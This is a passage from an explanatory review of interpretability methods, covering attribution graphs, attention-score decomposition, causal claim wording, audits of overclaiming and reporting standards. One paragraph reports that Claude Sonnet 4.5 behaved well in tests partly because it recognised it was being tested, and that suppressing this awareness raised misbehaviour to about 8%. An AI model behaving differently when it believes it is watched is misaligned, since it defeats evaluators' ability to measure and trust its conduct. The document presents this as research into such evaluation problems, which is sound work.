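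An error term has no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest to error terms. In the graph for a malware request written with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could show that features related to refusal were active, but not what had activated them.

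The features that a graph includes may still interact differently in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model, the effects on other features correlated fairly well with the graph's predictions (rank correlation 0.72). The direction of a disturbance was also similar in the model and the graph one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. In experiments on particular prompts, the researchers usually changed groups of features together and chose the layers where this had the largest effect, so these tests support a graph's broad outline more than its individual connections. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

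### Why frozen attention hides induction

If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" next. The attribution graph correctly shows a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to this prediction. An induction head attends to that "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph leaves out this essential step because it treats attention as fixed.

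The graph includes what each head's OV matrix moves but not how its QK matrix determined where to attend. Using the graph to predict the effect of removing the record of "Aunt" at "Sally" would therefore leave the attention to "Sally" unchanged, but in the real model that attention should fall. The researchers' own interventions would not reveal the difference, because they also froze the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that graphs can be "essentially useless" when attention is the important part of the computation.

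The few-shot circuit would have the same problem. A graph could show that a label is copied to the answer, but not that the label's class matches the new sentence, because the class affects the answer through the readers' keys. The graph would also omit the gate's effect on attention to the first token.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by breaking up the attention score itself. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate the residual stream as a sum of features. If feature f has activation a and direction v at the current position, and feature g has activation b and direction u at the earlier position, the pair contributes

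a b vᵀ W_QK u

to the head's attention score. Adding up all the pairs, together with error and constant terms, gives the full score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to a connection in the graph, so they know which heads' scores to examine.

For "Aunt Sally", the researchers found that the important heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already copied information about "Aunt" to "Sally". When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

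This result supports the two-step account of induction in a much larger model, with some differences. The attention scores of the heads that copied "Aunt" to "Sally" came mainly from matching first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr", not simply from attending to the previous token. The later heads matched categories as well as words. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" matched features for the token after "Mary", while features for the names of aunts and uncles matched separately. A test on random tokens would detect only the word matches.

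Later work has applied the same idea to looser patterns. In 2026, Anthropic researchers described in the Transformer Circuits Thread a head that finds earlier rhymes in poetry. At the end of a line with "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", and features for the shared vowel sound contribute most to its score. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues instead look for small groups of directions in a head's queries and keys that produce high attention when they align (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, 2026).

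Even a full breakdown of one score doesn't explain an attention pattern, because attention depends on how that score compares with the scores at all other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these other scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. A researcher looking at the matching labels would detect a gate like the one in the few-shot circuit only if they also thought to check the first token.

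## How a report can match its wording to its evidence

When Gao and Gao removed 20 attention heads from Qwen3-4B, the model's preference for the right label fell by 0.74 nats. A writer could claim that removing the heads lowered the preference, that the heads look up the labels, or that they are the mechanism of few-shot learning. These claims differ greatly in strength, and a reader who sees only the abstract can't tell which one the experiment supports. In 2026, two groups of researchers audited the wording of interpretability papers and proposed rules for improving it.

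### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three kinds of causal question. Pearl arranges them as rungs of a ladder because evidence that answers a question on one rung doesn't by itself answer a question on a higher rung.

Association is the lowest rung. If h is a head's output and y is the model's answer, the two are associated when

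p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

which means that knowing h changes how likely y is. Attention patterns and probes give evidence of this kind, since the researcher only observes the model.

Intervention is the middle rung. The experimenter sets the head's output to a chosen value h′ and checks whether the answer changes:

p(y | do(h = h′)) ≠ p(y)

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets. Ablation and activation patching measure the effect of setting such a value, usually as an average over many prompts.

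A counterfactual question, on the top rung, is about one case that has already happened. For example, if the model has just answered "Mary", would it have answered "John" if head 9.6 had produced a different output? In Pearl's procedure for answering, the researcher infers any hidden factors behind the observed case, changes the variable in question, and works out the result with the hidden factors held fixed.

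Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the middle step, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really intervention claims. This seems too strict for a claim about a single activation. A model's logits depend only on its weights and the prompt, so there are no hidden factors to infer, and rerunning the sentence with the changed output shows what the model would have predicted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise note that researchers can observe a network exactly and repeat an experiment perfectly.

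The criticism is stronger against claims such as "the model would have answered 'John' if it had not noticed the repeated name". Many changes to the activations could count as not noticing. The model's answer may also depend on whether backup heads can respond to the change, so the claim is incomplete until the report specifies what stays fixed.

Joshi and colleagues also assign common verbs to the rungs:

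| Rung | Typical experiments | Verbs for a claim about a head |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Attention patterns, probes | "correlates with", "predicts", "activates on" |
| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching | "affects", "influences", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "performs", "controls" |

"Mediates" needs more evidence than the other verbs in its row because it implies that an effect passes through the head from one part of the model to another. Path patching can show this, but a single ablation can't.

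The counterfactual row combines several claims. The claim that a head computes something covers many inputs, not one past case. Joshi and colleagues also place "the circuit" in this row because the phrase suggests that no other circuit exists. Elsewhere they explain that uniqueness depends on ruling out alternatives and is separate from the rungs. The ladder is therefore most useful for separating what researchers observed from what they changed.

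A researcher can earn some of the stronger verbs with specific tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions from Harding (2023) for saying that activations represent a property:

1. The activations carry information about the property, so a probe can detect it.
2. The model uses that information, so removing it makes the model worse at the task.
3. The activations can misrepresent the property. Patching in activations from an input that has the property should make the model treat another input as if it had the property too.

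Quirke's direction for addition and subtraction in Qwen met the first condition but not the third, because adding it did not make the model switch operations. The evidence on the third condition is stronger for the S-inhibition heads in the "Mary and John" circuit. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs that pointed to the wrong name's position, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A report can therefore reasonably say that the output of those heads represents the position of the repeated name.

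### An audit of 186 claims

To find out how often papers use wording that is too strong, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They gave each claim one rung for its method and another for its wording, and calculated

gap = max(0, rung of wording − rung of method)

For example, a paper that uses only a probe (rung 1) to claim that a model "encodes" grammatical number (rung 3) has a gap of 2. One claim had no method they could score. The other 185 divided as follows:

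| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 46.5% |
| 1 | 76 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 23 | 12.4% |

In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could be read as stronger than the evidence (95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%). The rate was about the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. The average rate was highest, at 64%, in the 16 papers on circuit discovery.

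Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of judgements with human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then coded all the claims again using fixed instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung, above the target of 0.6 they had set in advance, and 0.56 for the wording's rung, below the target.

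The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, depending on which model coded them. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% of claims when it followed the fixed instructions, compared with 53.5% in the main set. The confidence interval accounts for the choice of papers but not for this disagreement between coders, so it understates the true uncertainty.

The result also depends on how the coders treated common phrases. They marked "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper later said that other circuits might exist, and they counted "may encode" the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gaps came only from conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47%. They describe the study as a pilot that measures how a reader could misunderstand the wording, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

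### An audit of stated assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether interpretability researchers state their identification assumptions when they make causal claims. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from an experiment. Researchers in economics normally state these assumptions.

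The first sample was ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions informally. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three did so in part. One person classified all the papers, and the sample was too small and selective to estimate how common the practice is.

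In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, which would not show a section in the body of the paper. The second audit therefore adds almost no evidence to the first.

The two coders also disagreed often. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and is 1 when coders always agree, was 0.26. Kappa was 0.43 for whether a paper used a measure of success in place of an assumption. The count of papers that did this was 19 under a strict rule for settling disagreements and 26 under a permissive one. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could also mean that the categories are vague, or that abstracts contain too little information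 to apply them.

Lin and Liu's account of the "Mary and John" paper is partly wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten heads and never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. The circuit has 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers because they checked for heads they had missed. They also designed their completeness test to reveal parallel pathways, and they reported that the circuit failed the test's hardest version.

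Lin and Liu are right that Wang and colleagues' paper has no numbered list of assumptions. They suggest that it should have listed "the discovered circuit exhausts indirect-object-identification pathways" as an assumption to test, but Wang and colleagues had in effect already tested this and found evidence against it. A year later, Makelov and colleagues gave a more specific warning that patching a single direction can activate a dormant pathway, but Wang and colleagues had not used that kind of patching.

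### The proposed disclosure rule

The recommendation doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the audit. Lin and Liu want authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them.
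4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if important assumptions fail.

For activation patching, they list three assumptions. Earlier experiments show how each can fail and suggest a check.

| Assumption | How it can fail | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit completeness: the chosen components include every causal pathway | A backup head outside the circuit can also produce the answer | Remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compare them |
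| Pathway exclusivity: the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway | Patching one direction activates a unit that is normally silent | Patch the whole component and see whether the effect remains |
| Metric sufficiency: the score captures the behaviour under study | The logit difference improves only because the patch lowers the wrong answer | Report the logits of both answers |

Not every claim depends on all of these assumptions. "Patching this head raised the logit difference by 1.2 on these prompts" describes a measurement, so it is true even if the circuit is incomplete, but the claim that the head is part of the only route to the answer depends on the circuit being complete. A list that links each assumption to the sentence that depends on it is therefore much more useful than a standard list copied into every paper.

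### Objections and replies

One objection is that the verbs are harmless conventions. Interpretability researchers often write "encodes" when they mean that a probe can detect something, and "the circuit" may just mean the circuit they found. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and their own paper is inconsistent about "encodes". Its coding rules put the word on the top rung, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim. They also describe an unnamed paper that claims to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its wording goes beyond its method, yet several groups have replicated the findings.

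Joshi and colleagues reply that people outside the field, such as policymakers, don't know these conventions and may rely on the abstract. Authors can meet this concern and keep familiar words such as "encodes" if they define them at first use. A definition helps less with "the mechanism", because many readers will assume there is only one.

A deeper objection is that usefulness matters more than identifying the right explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. They now judge most work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen to track progress towards a larger goal. Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved 0% of the time in tests for harmful behaviour, partly because it could often detect that it was being tested.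 When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. This exposed a problem with the tests without a complete circuit. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed out that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative about new situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues raise a similar worry about a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now", which could score well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They also count a falsifiable prediction from an explanation as a proxy task, so a good test of a circuit can meet both standards.

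Researchers had hoped that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but the new probes mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues conclude that proxy tasks are valuable, because measuring how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations had not revealed the problem. Joshi and colleagues say that a theory of identifiability makes such failures predictable, since the training data did not determine which features would generalise. They make this argument after the results were known, so it supports the theory less than a successful prediction would.

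The pragmatic view is persuasive about which projects are worth doing, but it doesn't change what an experiment supports. "Subtracting this direction raised the rate from 0% to about 8% in these tests" is a well-supported intervention claim. "The model would misbehave 8% of the time outside tests" also requires that the subtraction changed little besides the model's awareness of being tested, and that the tests resemble real use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a safety guarantee needs a much more exact one.

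Some researchers may also worry that strict rules would keep inconclusive results from being published. Such results can be very useful. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both papers were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, partial results and criticisms that are too small for a paper.

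None of these proposals requires a result to be conclusive. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist should not discourage exploratory work, and Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that researchers can revise. Lin and Liu's rule would not apply to papers that describe results without causal language. They admit that assumption sections could become formalities, and want reviewers to look for real tests. Olsson and colleagues had already published uncertain findings in another way, by grading their evidence on induction heads separately for each claim and model size.

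### Four wordings of one result

The following experiment is invented. Researchers give a model 500 prompts, each a list of random tokens written twice. Replacing the output of head 5.2 with its mean lowers the log-probability of the correct next token by 0.60 nats on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.68. This cuts the token's probability by about 45% in a typical case. Ablating any one of the other 35 heads in layers 4 to 6 lowers the log-probability by at most 0.15 nats. Without head 5.2, the model still ranks the correct token first 84% of the time, down from 91%.

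| Wording | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "On repeated random tokens, mean-ablating head 5.2 lowers the right token's log-probability by 0.60 nats, more than ablating any other head in layers 4 to 6." | Nothing more. The experiment measured this. |
| "Head 5.2 performs induction." | Prefix-matching and copying scores on new random lists, then path patching that changes the record of the preceding token and shows that the head's attention moves to match |
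| "Head 5.2 belongs to a circuit that accounts for how the model continues repeated lists." | A full list of the circuit's heads and connections, a test with everything else ablated, and tests that remove the same heads from the circuit and the model |
| "Head 5.2 is the mechanism of in-context learning in this model." | Ablations on natural text and few-shot tasks, evidence that the head can produce the ability with little outside help, and a thorough search for other mechanisms |

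The second wording describes a step, so the experiment must change the input to that step. A head that copies what earlier layers already predict could cause the same drop of 0.60 nats. The third wording could be true, but the experiment identified only one head, and a circuit needs others.

The last wording is an overclaim. In the invented result, the model usually continues the list correctly without head 5.2, so the head can't be the only mechanism even for repeated lists. The prompts also don't test other kinds of in-context learning, such as inferring a task from examples.

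Some shorter phrases are just as misleading. "Head 5.2 contributes 0.60 nats" may understate the head's contribution, since self-repair can hide part of it. "Copying requires head 5.2" is false for most of these prompts.

Before claiming that "head 5.2 matters for copying but not for arithmetic", a report should check that the model can do arithmetic. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), the small model DistilGPT-2 copied correctly on 90% of 200 prompts but got none of 200 arithmetic prompts right. No ablation could lower an accuracy of zero, so a reader could not tell from an unchanged arithmetic score whether the head was specific to copying.

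### What to report

Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples as a common problem and note that the field has no established reporting practices. Biologists faced a similar problem with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once, and agreed on a minimum set of details that every study should report. Lan and colleagues use this as a precedent for interpretability.

Details that look minor can decide the result. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared a naive way of ablating heads with the correct one across DistilGPT-2's 72 heads. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.001, so a ranking from the naive method would have been useless. The number of random controls matters as well. If k of N random controls have an effect at least as large as the chosen heads, a common estimate of the p-value is

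p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

Even if the chosen heads beat every control, the p-value can't fall below about 0.05 with 20 controls or about 0.001 with 1,000.

A report on a head or circuit should therefore include at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and training checkpoint, and any other models in which the researchers tried the experiment |
| Behaviour | The quantity measured, how it was averaged, and the intact model's score |
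| Inputs | How the researchers chose or generated the prompts, how many they used, and which they kept for testing |
| Components | The heads, connections and token positions in the claim, and the parts of the model that the analysis left out |
| Intervention and baseline | The exact point of the change, what replaced the original activation, and whether later components could respond |
| Controls | The effect of the same intervention on comparable heads, and for a learned map, its score on an untrained network |
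| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, the spread across individual prompts, and how much the result changes with new samples and settings |
| Unexplained remainder | The gap between the circuit and the full model in either direction, and any components whose function is unknown |
| Failed predictions | What the researchers expected before each test, and what happened instead |
| Untested cases | The kinds of prompt, tasks, model sizes and rival explanations that the experiments did not cover |
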